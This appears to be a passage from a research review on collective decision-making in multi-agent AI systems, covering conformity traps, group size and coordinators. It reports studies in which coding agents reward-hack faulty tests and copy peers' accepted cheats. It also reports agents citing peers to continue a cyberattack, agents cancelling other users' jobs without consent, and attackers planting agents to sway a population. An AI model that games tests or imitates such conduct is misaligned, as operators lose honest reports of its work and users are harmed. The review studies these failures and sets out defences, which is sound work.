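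Agents should object to specific claims. Supporters can test an objection such as "This library fails on files larger than a gigabyte." A general instruction to be critical resembles the untargeted stop signals that leave a deadlock in place. Agents should not object to an option merely because they support its rival, as bees do. *Waggle* tried objections to named claims on language models, but only as part of a larger set of rules.

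An agent that receives a credible objection should withdraw its support and stay undecided until it has inspected the evidence. The uncommitted robots did not do this inspection. They adopted the next opinion they heard and only then began to measure its quality. The evidence for pausing instead of switching directly comes from the bees and robots. *Waggle* shows only that language-model agents can withdraw a commitment and form a better one.

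Cross-inhibition is most useful where no coordinator can count the votes. A coordinator can get much the same behaviour by setting a minimum standard. If two fixes both fail the standard, the search continues. If both pass and the tests cannot separate them, the coordinator picks one at random. It can also lower the standard as a deadline approaches, provided that a poor choice is safer than none. This rule comes from Pais and colleagues' model. Its advantage is that agents do not have to suppress one another's views, but it needs an absolute measure of quality, because a ranking cannot show whether the best option is good enough to use.

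The evidence from nest choice may also not apply to repeated decisions. *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments* extends the bee models to choosing between feeders that change in quality, where the form of inhibition strongly affects how well a colony adapts. A population of agents that chooses its tools every day should therefore test whether its rule for ending a deadlock also lets it switch to another option later.

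Some disagreements are better left unresolved. Zakir and colleagues note that a slim majority, which cross-inhibition would hide, can alert a human operator to a difficult choice. They also suggest that ants may lack a stop signal because a divided colony can reunite days later. Agents that can build a prototype with each of two libraries with little effort are in a similar position to the ants, and can compare the prototypes before any agent has to give way.

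## Limiting the spread of bad practices and mistaken norms

A population can also settle on a way of behaving that its members never discussed or voted on. Agents that share a code repository may all adopt the same format for error messages, or the same trick for getting code past a faulty test. No quorum marks the decision, and the practice can continue after the task that started it has ended.

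### How a convention forms

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in Science Advances in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents drawn at random from a population of 24 each picked a name from the same ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they differed. Each agent's prompt listed its last five games but did not mention a wider population, so the agents had no reason to aim for general agreement.

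The agents reached general agreement anyway. With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using one name by about the fifteenth round, and populations of 200 also converged. As more games end in a match on one name, that name fills the agents' memories, so they choose it more often.

Factors other than luck can influence which name wins. In a version with only two names, Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first game, which is indistinguishable from chance. They almost always kept their name after a match and switched after a mismatch. These rules alone favour neither name, since two mismatched agents swap names.

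The bias appeared in the third game. Agents that had played M and then Q, and whose partners had chosen the other name both times, went back to M 85 per cent of the time. Agents that had played Q and then M, also without a match, went back to Q 45 per cent of the time. This difference was enough for all 40 populations to settle on M. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled on M in 26 of 40 runs, which could be chance.

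A population can have a preference that no test of a single new agent would reveal. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how four models respond to each possible history and used the results to simulate populations of many sizes. Contact between agents could strengthen or reverse an individual preference, or create one where there was none. In one case, the reversal occurred only in groups of six or more.

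Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, every run that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A trial with a handful of agents therefore may not show how hundreds will behave. When replicate worlds all produce the same norm, the reason may be a shared bias rather than any merit in the norm.

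### How a committed minority overturns a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues then started populations in full agreement on one name and added agents that always used the other. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to convert the rest, with their percentage of the population in brackets.

| Model | Population | To overturn the name the population favours | To overturn the other name |
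|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured name without any outside pressure. Llama 3's low numbers cannot be compared directly with the others, because its agents remembered only three games and the researchers ran each test three times.

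An earlier experiment with people put the tipping point at about 25 per cent. The models here are old, but their results vary widely, which is a good reason not to treat 25 per cent, or any other fixed share, as a safety margin for AI agents. A single persistent agent may overturn a convention that the population would not have chosen by itself.

### Measuring the pull of the majority

Agents in the naming game learn about the population one partner at a time, but in many real systems they can see what everyone is doing. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured how strongly seeing everyone's choices draws an agent to the majority. They gave an agent a list of all the other agents' current choices between two arbitrary options, A and B, asked it to choose, and repeated this with different numbers of agents choosing each option.

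Let *m* be the share of agents that back A minus the share that back B, so that *m* runs from −1 to 1. For nearly every model, the probability that the agent chooses A followed the curve

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−2β*m*))

β (beta) measures how strongly the majority influences an agent. At β = 0, the agent chooses either option with equal probability. When 75 per cent of the others back A, *m* is 0.5. The agent then chooses A with probability 73 per cent if β is 1 and 88 per cent if β is 2. If β is below 1, a majority that arises by chance fades.

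Complete agreement requires a stronger pull toward the majority. When all the others back A, an agent still chooses B with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of *N* agents has about *N*e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number falls below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of *N*, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

In most of the models, the pull to conform weakened as the group grew, so groups above a certain size could not agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000. The pull was generally stronger in more capable models. In three newer models tested later, it stayed the same or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents, so large size may no longer protect a population from conformity.

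### How a population gets trapped

Real options are seldom arbitrary, and models lean towards some of them. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added this bias to the curve as a number *h*, which is positive if the model leans towards A:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−2β(*m* + *h*)))

In a large population with β at 2 and *h* at 0.2, an agent chooses A 69 per cent of the time when the others are evenly split, so these agents clearly prefer A. The table shows what happens from other starting points.

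| Share that backs A now | Probability that the next agent chooses A | Support for A |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.7% | Grows |
| 20% | 16.8% | Shrinks |
| 30% | 31.0% | Grows |
| 50% | 69.0% | Grows |

As in van de Rijt's test of self-correction, the population stops changing where the two percentages are equal, here at about 6, 29 and 99 per cent. Nearly everyone ends up backing A if its support starts above the tipping point of 29 per cent, but support settles at about 6 per cent if it starts lower, even though every agent would lean towards A if the others were evenly divided. Support stays at that level even though these agents keep revising their choices, unlike agents in a cascade, which choose once.

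A trap of this kind requires β above 1 and a bias smaller than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of the hyperbolic tangent. For a β of 2 the limit is 0.27, so the trap disappears if agents choose A more than 74 per cent of the time when the others are evenly split. For a β of 3 the limit is 0.43, and even agents that choose A 93 per cent of the time can get stuck on B. Strong conformity can therefore override a strong preference.

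De Marzo and colleagues fitted the curve to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. More than 60 per cent of the pairs fell within the trap's range for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. When the researchers started populations with 95 per cent of agents holding the opinion the model was biased against, the formula predicted well which populations would keep that opinion.

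They also showed that a temporary minority can change a group's opinion lastingly. On a contested question about gender, they added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to 50 ordinary ones. The ordinary agents adopted a new position and kept it after the 35 were removed. On renewable energy, where Gemma's bias is stronger, even 225 such agents produced no lasting change.

De Marzo and colleagues call the trapped state misaligned, meaning only that it contradicts the model's own leaning. Most of the pairs were political positions and a few were tastes, such as pizza or pasta, so neither side was the right answer. The conditions also favoured conformity, because agents saw labels without reasons, could not see their own previous choice and answered with little or no reasoning. Rewording the prompt moved some pairs into or out of the range where the trap occurs.

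Evidence is divided on whether models conform to a majority when a question has a clear answer. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked models the same question many times with and without a fabricated consensus, and found that leading models conform. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), models ignored a unanimous wrong majority on simple perceptual questions, though one conformed when the prompt named the psychology experiment behind the test. Conformity is therefore a greater danger for matters of judgement and custom than for questions an agent can easily settle itself.

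### How cheating spreads

Honeybees offer less guidance about bad practices, because a scout shares her swarm's interest in a good home and has nothing to gain by cheating. Coding agents can gain by cheating, because developers often judge them by automatic tests that an agent can pass without doing the job, a practice called reward hacking.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how reward hacking spreads, with designs and analyses fixed in advance. The experiments used six leading models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round. Four-fifths of these agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An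 honest agent therefore had to fail the test or report the task.

Seven per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams whose members could read one another's earlier submissions, 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The researchers did not prompt these cheats, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. When Vaid planted the cheats, one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

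Luna's starting figure seems to have been high because agents took one sentence in the team instructions as permission to cheat. The sentence said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone with this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only four of 68 team members that worked without it when the record was empty.

An accepted cheat also shows other agents how to cheat. Agents copied fewer cheats when the record marked them as rejected, but most agents still copied them. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Catching a cheat is therefore of limited use if other agents can still see the method in the record.

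Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over the next three rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. This comparison is a correlation, but the planted cheats in the smaller teams support the view that cheating neighbours caused the difference. Diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others, is an unlikely cause, because agents in teams of 256 hardly ever cheated when the record was empty.

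AI agents reasoned similarly in a real incident in 2026, when they cited their peers' conduct as a reason to continue a cyberattack. However, Anderson cautions in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that these agents were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

### When a cheat dies out

A cheat can also pass between different models. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open-weight models until they cheated, then showed the resulting code to other models as examples. After seeing three to ten examples from one of these small models, Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated in 69 to 77 per cent of attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 52 to 85 per cent. GPT-5.5 cheated in less than 1 per cent, but when its first attempt failed and it received the error report, it went on to cheat in 15 to 25 per cent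 of cases.

Whether the practice then grows depends on how much honest work surrounds it. Suppose that a small fraction *x* of the solutions in circulation are cheats and that each agent sees *k* of them. The chance that it sees one cheat is about *kx*. If it then cheats with probability θ (theta), it produces *kx*θ cheats per attempt. If it solves the problem honestly with probability *u*, the fraction of cheats in the next generation is about *x* multiplied by

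*R* = *k*θ / *u*

Cheating spreads if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1, as with the reproduction number of a disease. With five examples, a θ of 10 per cent and an honest success rate of 80 per cent, *R* is 0.63. On harder problems, where the honest success rate is 40 per cent, *R* is 1.25 and cheating spreads among the same agents.

The experiments followed this pattern. In chains where each generation of agents learned from the one before, honest solutions diluted the cheats across the full set of problems. But on hard problems, agents in some chains kept cheating after the original source of the cheats was gone. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one type of cheat became more common over the generations, as did code comments justifying it. A population is therefore most at risk on tasks that its members can rarely do properly.

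Selection can also spread cheating. Several coordinating agents gave the cheating model more work than its honest counterpart, apparently because its record of passed tests looked better.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The table shows how several measures changed cheating in Vaid's experiments, all with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Measure | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
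| One warning in the team chat, before acceptance | 76% | 15% |
| Two warnings in the team chat, before acceptance | 76% | 3% |
| Warnings from honest agents in networks of 256 | 30% | 12% |
| An honest agent's report in the record of submissions | 96% | 93% |
| A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Handing the next problem to a fresh agent with only written notes | 70% | 39% |

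**Hiding peers' conduct** has the best support, since agents that saw no cheats seldom cheated unless their instructions seemed to permit it. But it prevents agents from building on one another's work. Hiding only the labels is not enough, since 74 of 84 agents still copied a cheat without them. A compromise is to withhold each submission until it passes tests that the agents cannot see. Vaid recommends requiring such tests before calling work accepted. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record stops the spread.

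A separate reviewing agent can help decide what to release. Hu and colleagues found that reviewers blocked most cheats, but most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the original test. Even the strictest reviewers rejected some genuine solutions. An operator should therefore withhold the test result from the reviewer and check a sample of the solutions it rejects.

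In a conformity trap, hiding the tally of other agents' choices directly removes the pull towards the majority. If agents that cannot see a tally behave as they do when the others are evenly split, 69 per cent of the trapped population in the example would choose A at their next turn. Harmless conventions do not require this safeguard, and a designer who wants a particular file format can put it in every agent's instructions before the population settles on another.

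**Resetting memory** works only if the practice is stored in what the operator resets. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 per cent cheated on the next within the same conversation. Among fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated, close to the 32 per cent for agents that had never seen an accepted cheat. But the agents in De Marzo and colleagues' populations had no memory and still stayed trapped, because each new choice depended on the visible choices of the others. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes ideas that survive resets because agents write them into files. The operator therefore has to clean the shared records as well as the agents' memories. Even then, a population with a built-in bias, such as the Llama agents that always settled on M, would probably return to the same convention.

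**Mixing models** is the least certain remedy. The studies of conventions and conformity used copies of one model in each population, so they do not show whether a mixed population would escape a bad norm. Different models also tended to favour the same opinion in De Marzo and colleagues' pairs, which limits what a mixture could correct. Agents may be less inclined to follow a different kind of agent, as the title of *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) suggests. That paper cites an experiment in which people followed a wrong majority 58 per cent of the time when it came from their own group and 8 per cent when it came from outsiders.

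Cheating spread easily between models, however, and no developer's models reliably resisted it. One Claude model was the most resistant in Vaid's experiments, while another was among the least resistant in Hu and colleagues'. The value of adding a model depends on whether it copies the practice that worries the operator. The operator can measure this in a short trial with planted examples.

Adding steadfast agents can move a population out of a bad stable state. In the example with β at 2 and *h* at 0.2, adding five agents that always back A for every 100 ordinary ones removes the stable state at 6 per cent. The population then moves to A and stays there after the added agents leave. An attacker would need about 40 steadfast agents per 100 ordinary ones to push it from A to B. This advantage comes from the ordinary agents' own bias and disappears as that bias approaches zero.

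Steadfast agents should also warn the others. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 30 per cent even though a quarter of the agents were planted to submit correct code without comment. Their example may even have encouraged cheating, because correct code failed the faulty test. In another experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. Warnings that named the faulty test and the rule worked much better, but they had to come early. After a single warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82 per cent if the record had already labelled it acceptable.

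Where a warning appears matters too, since a report in the record of submissions made almost no difference. *Mind Viruses* also found that self-spreading ideas did not take hold in agents explicitly warned about them. An agent that finds a faulty test should therefore be able to alert the whole team and suspend acceptance of submissions until someone repairs the test.

Attackers can use steadfast agents as well. De Marzo and colleagues point out that each agent responds to the majority it sees, so a small group that posts more than the others can look like a large one. An operator can limit this by controlling who may add agents and by showing each agent's position only once, however often it posts.

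## Choosing the size of the group, its connections and who is responsible

One agent working alone cannot follow a crowd, split into camps or leave a problem for another agent to fix. A designer should therefore find out whether the task needs a group before setting quorums and rules for objections.

### Whether the task needs a group

Groups usually use more computation than one agent, and may score higher for that reason alone. To correct for this, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose the collaboration gain, which is the group's score divided by the best score one agent can reach with the same total computing budget. Suppose one agent solves 70 per cent of a set of problems and a group of ten solves 80 per cent. If one agent with ten times its usual budget solves 84 per cent by checking its work and trying again, the collaboration gain is 80/84,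 or about 0.95, and the budget is better spent on one agent.

In Anthropic's search for security flaws, a group of agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws and lone agents found 21, but the group used four times as many tokens, so its lead was only about 3 to 1 per token. Half of the group's finds were also outside the core code assigned to the lone agents. The larger budget and wider search area therefore explain most of the gap. Some of that wider search may be a real benefit of coordination, since Anthropic reports that the group's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. A fair test would give lone agents the same token budget and let them search all the code.

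The overlap between the two methods is more informative than the ratio. The group found 12 (57 per cent) of the 21 flaws that the lone agents found. If it also found 57 per cent of all the detectable flaws in the core code, the roughly 133 it found there imply a total of about 230, and the two methods together missed about 90 of them. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The true total is probably higher, because copies of one model tend to find the same easy flaws.

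In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared one agent with several kinds of group on the same budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six tasks. In groups without contact, a program simply joined the agents' outputs. In groups where everyone saw everyone, the agents debated until they reached a consensus. In coordinated groups, one agent divided up the work and combined the results. The table shows average success rates on five of the tasks.

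| Task | One agent | No contact | Everyone sees everyone | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 61% | 63% |
| Research on the web | 32% | 21% | 35% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 66% | 62% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44% | 49% | 51% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 33% | 28% |

Agents can research the parts of a financial question, such as company filings and regulatory news, at the same time. In crafting an object, each step depends on the one before. A lone agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and finish in three turns. A coordinated group assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see. Averaged over all six tasks, groups did 0.3 per cent worse than one agent.

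Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. The rule held for 94 per cent of the model and task combinations they checked in software repair and command-line work. It is only a rule of thumb, because the statistical evidence weakens considerably when the analysis accounts for there being only six tasks, and the office tasks in the table are an exception. The fixed budget also left each member of a group with fewer turns than a lone agent had. An operator who can give every member a full budget may see better results, at a higher cost.

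### Large and small swarms

Larger honeybee swarms have more scouts, which can help or hurt their choice of nest site. Schaerf, Makinson and colleagues (2013), in *Do small swarms have an advantage when house hunting?*, simulated swarms of different sizes. When there were only two sites and scouts discovered one later than the other, larger swarms chose the better site less often, probably because many scouts can build up support for the first site before any scout reports the second. When there were many sites that scouts could find at any time, larger swarms chose better because they discovered sites sooner.

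The second situation is closer to what real swarms face. In field experiments, larger swarms committed more scouts, and a preliminary analysis of their dances suggested that these swarms found sites faster. The experiments did not establish that larger swarms end up in better homes.

In *Decision making by small and large house-hunting ant colonies*, Franks, Dornhaus and colleagues had small and large rock ant colonies choose the best nest from a set of mediocre ones. Both chose equally well, but the large colonies found the best nest sooner, probably because they could send out more scouts. Large colonies are also more likely to split, and a higher quorum should reduce that risk.

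Both results suggest that extra members are more useful for finding options than for judging them. A designer can therefore use many agents to search and fewer to inspect what they find.

### Why a small group can beat a large one

Under Condorcet's theorem, larger groups decide more accurately, but only if members err independently. In *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, Kao and Couzin (2014) modelled a group whose members share some of their evidence. The group votes between two options, and each member follows either a private cue or a shared one. Members read the private cue independently, so some may get it right while others get it wrong, whereas the shared cue is right or wrong for everyone at once.

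Suppose agents are choosing between two software libraries. Each agent has a 0.6 probability of relying on its own test and a 0.4 probability of relying on a guide that all of them have read. Each test has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and the guide has a 60 per cent chance. When the guide is right, an agent votes correctly with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4, or 82 per cent. When the guide is wrong, an agent votes correctly only if it relies on its own test and that test is right, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 per cent. The table shows how often the majority is right.

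| Agents | When the guide is right | When the guide is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 42% | 66% |
| 3 | 91% | 38% | 70% |
| 7 | 98% | 33% | 72% |
| 21 | Nearly 100% | 23% | 69% |
| 101 | Nearly 100% | 5% | 62% |

A group of seven agents is the most accurate here, and a group of 101 is less accurate than a single agent. When the guide is wrong, slightly more than half of the votes are wrong on average, so a correct majority depends on luck. Seven agents still reach one a third of the time, but 101 agents hardly ever do. As the group grows further, its accuracy falls to that of the guide, 60 per cent, even though most agents rely on their own tests.

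A large group escapes this limit if its members use private evidence often enough. If *p* is the probability that a member follows the private cue and *r* is that cue's accuracy, the condition is

*p* > 1/(2*r*)

With *r* at 0.7, *p* must exceed 0.71. If the agents relied on their own tests 80 per cent of the time instead of 60, a group of 101 would be right more than 95 per cent of the time. Getting agents to test for themselves therefore improves accuracy far more than finding the ideal group size.

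Kao and Couzin calculate that large groups do best in only 31 per cent of the combinations of *p* and the two accuracies. That figure treats every combination as equally likely, so it does not predict how often large groups fail in practice. Small groups are not always better. In a second model, changes in the surroundings sometimes make every member less accurate at once, as a tempting wrong answer does, and the best size is usually either one member or as many as possible.

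### Which agents should see one another

The way a designer connects the agents changes which errors are likely, but no arrangement removes mistakes that all the agents would make alone.

| Connections | Less likely | More likely |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | Cascades and the spread of bad practices | Duplicated work, and facts that stay with one agent |
| Everyone sees everyone | Overlooking a lead or fact that one agent reports | Cascades and early agreement on a wrong answer |
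| Clusters with few links | A cascade that reaches the whole population | Facts stuck in one cluster, and splits between clusters |
| One coordinator | Duplicated, conflicting or forgotten work | Mistakes by the coordinator that affect everyone |

Groups whose agents had no contact with each other did worst on four of the five tasks in the earlier table. This result gives little evidence about how well separate voting works, because the program that combined the agents' outputs didn't compare their answers or count votes.

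The duplicated work is partly avoidable. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents saw the same record and chose which resource to request for their jobs. A group could complete up to eight jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised the average from 6.00 to 7.25 jobs with OpenAI's Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 with Gemini. When all nine got the same number, Sol's average fell to 5.12 and Gemini's was 5.50. Total demand for the most requested resource was almost the same in both cases, but individual numbers spread it more evenly across the groups. The remedy failed with Claude Haiku, whose agents all requested the same resource whatever number they saw.

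When every agent communicates with every other, the number of connections grows much faster than the group. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 100 agents form 4,950. Kim and colleagues counted 7.2 reasoning turns for one agent, 26.1 for a debating group and 27.7 for a coordinated one. When they tried groups of up to nine agents on a fixed budget, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while debating groups of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that groups developing applications used the fewest tokens per agent at about eight agents, although total token use kept rising. That result concerns token use, so it doesn't show that eight is the best size for making decisions.

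Dividing agents into small clusters is a compromise in which each cluster makes a decision and the clusters then combine their results. Kao and Couzin (2019), in *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, showed that this always discards information. Suppose nine agents form three clusters of three. Two clusters back option A by two votes to one, and the third backs B unanimously. A wins by two clusters to one, although five of the nine agents prefer B. If the agents are independent and each is right 60 per cent of the time, using clusters instead of a single majority vote lowers accuracy from 73.3 to 71.6 per cent.

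When members share evidence, dividing a large group into clusters can improve accuracy because it makes the group behave like a smaller one. The gain may be slight. In the example with the guide, dividing 99 agents into nine clusters of 11 raises accuracy by little more than one percentage point. Clusters may be more useful for containing cheats and early mistakes, which cannot pass from one cluster to another if the clusters exchange only finished verdicts.

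In Kim and colleagues' experiments, agents with a coordinator left out facts established earlier in 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.2 per cent for agents that debated and 24.1 per cent for agents that worked without contact. When agents in a coordinated group also exchanged messages with each other, coordination failures, such as conflicts over who does what, rose from 1.8 to 12.4 per cent.

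The paper also reports that groups without contact amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for coordinated groups. These figures estimate the extra computation that failures cause. The groups failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent, and the amplification figures did not predict success once the analysis controlled for other measures.

### When nobody checks the whole

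If each agent builds one part of a system, all of them may do their jobs and still produce something dangerous. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues studied this with five Claude models in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient within $1,000.

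No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the average cost was at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to give up, knowing that a missed case would be fatal.

A lone agent wrote the whole program, while in a team a manager divided it among eight coders who could not message one another. The share of cases caught was lower for teams than for lone agents, by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the difference was 3 points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 with the other models. So testing a lone agent, or a team on another task, does not show how safe a team will be.

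Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the difference on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. They had a model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered that it was missing sick patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often, even though any of their nine agents could have done them. Together, the three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the difference. This is a correlation, and the model that read the transcripts had access to each program's results, which may have influenced its notes. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the difference for only one model.

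Diffusion of responsibility was an unlikely cause of cheating in Vaid's experiments, where each agent had a complete problem to solve. The risk seems greater when each agent is responsible for only part of a problem. Still, it is often sensible for an agent to stay within its assigned part, because rewriting other agents' work can also do harm.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager named one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and gave all the coders a written specification of the whole system's safety requirements. With both, teams did about as well as lone agents on the sepsis task. On the news task, they came within a few points of lone agents with every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams were still 8 points behind. Having a lead made teams more likely to test the whole program and fix it. The specification hardly affected testing, and seems to have worked by making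 coders more cautious within their own parts of the program.

Other measures were less dependable:

- A group chat partly helped two of the stronger models on the sepsis task, but was unreliable overall.
- Having agents review one another's work was also unreliable, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.
- Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap on the sepsis task.

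The lead had both the duty and the power to act, which a reviewer or a participant in a chat may lack. A similar role helped in consulting, where teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. An ethics lead outside the chain of command raised the teams' ethics scores above a lone agent's.

The standard in these results is the lone agent's choice, which is reasonable for a model trained to act well alone but may not be the right balance between cost and safety. An operator who knows what balance is acceptable should write it into the specification instead of leaving agents to reconcile goals that cannot all be met.

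### One agent for everyone or one for each user

Responsibility is harder to assign when agents serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served all users with teams in which each user had their own agent. In one of its four settings, 4 to 16 researchers wanted to run computing jobs on a shared token budget too small to run them all. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value and the teams achieved 30 per cent. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 32 and 12 per cent. Teams whose agents could not exchange messages achieved 7 per cent with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5.

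Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. In teams of four, 66 per cent of Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once, compared with 10 per cent in teams of sixteen, though the jobs also differed between team sizes. Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead with no jobs of its own and instructions to rank everyone's jobs by value. With these changes, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent, even when the lead could only give advice. Teams of sixteen improved but still did not outperform the single agent.

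In another setting, four agents had to merge software fixes before a release, with too little time to merge them all. Teams achieved about 80 per cent of the best possible value, compared with more than 90 per cent for the single agent, because they seldom merged the most valuable fixes first. When every agent knew the release manager's priorities and a lead dropped the least important fix, teams reached 97 per cent. Opus 5 teams did about as well without the lead, so they had lacked a shared order of priority.

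A lead did not help when the problem was unread messages. In the third setting, personal assistants placed shared food orders and travel bookings, and one user had a special request. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams. In at least 94 per cent of the teams' runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view in only 47 to 67 per cent. When the researchers reran attempts in which Opus 5 teams had failed, 46 per cent succeeded with no changes, 47 per cent when only a lead could place the order, and 73 per cent when a program blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

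Messages between agents did not always help. In the fourth setting, a clinic with a full calendar, agents could read shared patient notes, and for four of the five models, teams without direct messages did at least as well as teams with them. Clearer instructions helped much more. With Opus 5, success rose from 71 to 95 per cent when agents were told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. The single agent scored 84 per cent, but apparently without those instructions.

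Users may have reasons not to share a single agent, even though it scored higher. It has to see everyone's requests, which they may want to keep private, and it decides whose request to sacrifice. The total score can also be high when some users are treated unfairly. With GPT and Qwen models, agents in the token-budget teams cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, and those runs usually scored higher than runs without this interference.

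### What to entrust to a coordinator

A coordinator is most valuable when work must happen in a particular order, when agents compete for a limited resource or when somebody has to check that the parts fit together. Giving an agent the title of coordinator is not enough to improve the work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game. In some groups, one agent was the chief executive and assigned all the work, but this made little difference, and every version of the game was poor.

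A coordinator's mistakes affect everyone. If it misreports 5 per cent of the group's decisions, adding agents cannot make the group right more than 95 per cent of the time. Its instructions can also act like the shared guide in the libraries example. If the coordinator hints at an answer when it assigns the work, many agents may follow the hint, and a large group can be no more reliable than the coordinator.

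A more capable coordinator reduces this risk, but the money may be better spent on more capable workers. In Kim and colleagues' tests on web research, groups with strong workers and a weak coordinator outperformed groups with weak workers and a strong coordinator in all three model families.

The coordinator should therefore organise the work without influencing the agents' judgements. It can assign tasks, set priorities and keep the shared list of options, while agents record their judgements in a log that it cannot alter. A separate safety lead, preferably running on a model that makes different mistakes, should test the finished result and be able to stop its release. Any agent should also be able to alert a person without going through the coordinator or the safety lead, in case either has gone wrong.

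Ordinary code can do any part of the job that follows a fixed rule, as the program that held back orders did. An operator can test such a program exhaustively, and no persuasive message will change its behaviour. Code is also the more realistic choice when agents on a platform belong to different companies, because the companies may never agree on a lead but must all obey the platform's checks.

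## Testing the whole population before and during use

Tests of single agents cannot show whether a group will copy an early mistake, stop too soon or fail to decide. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, therefore recommends testing the assembled system under conditions close to real use.

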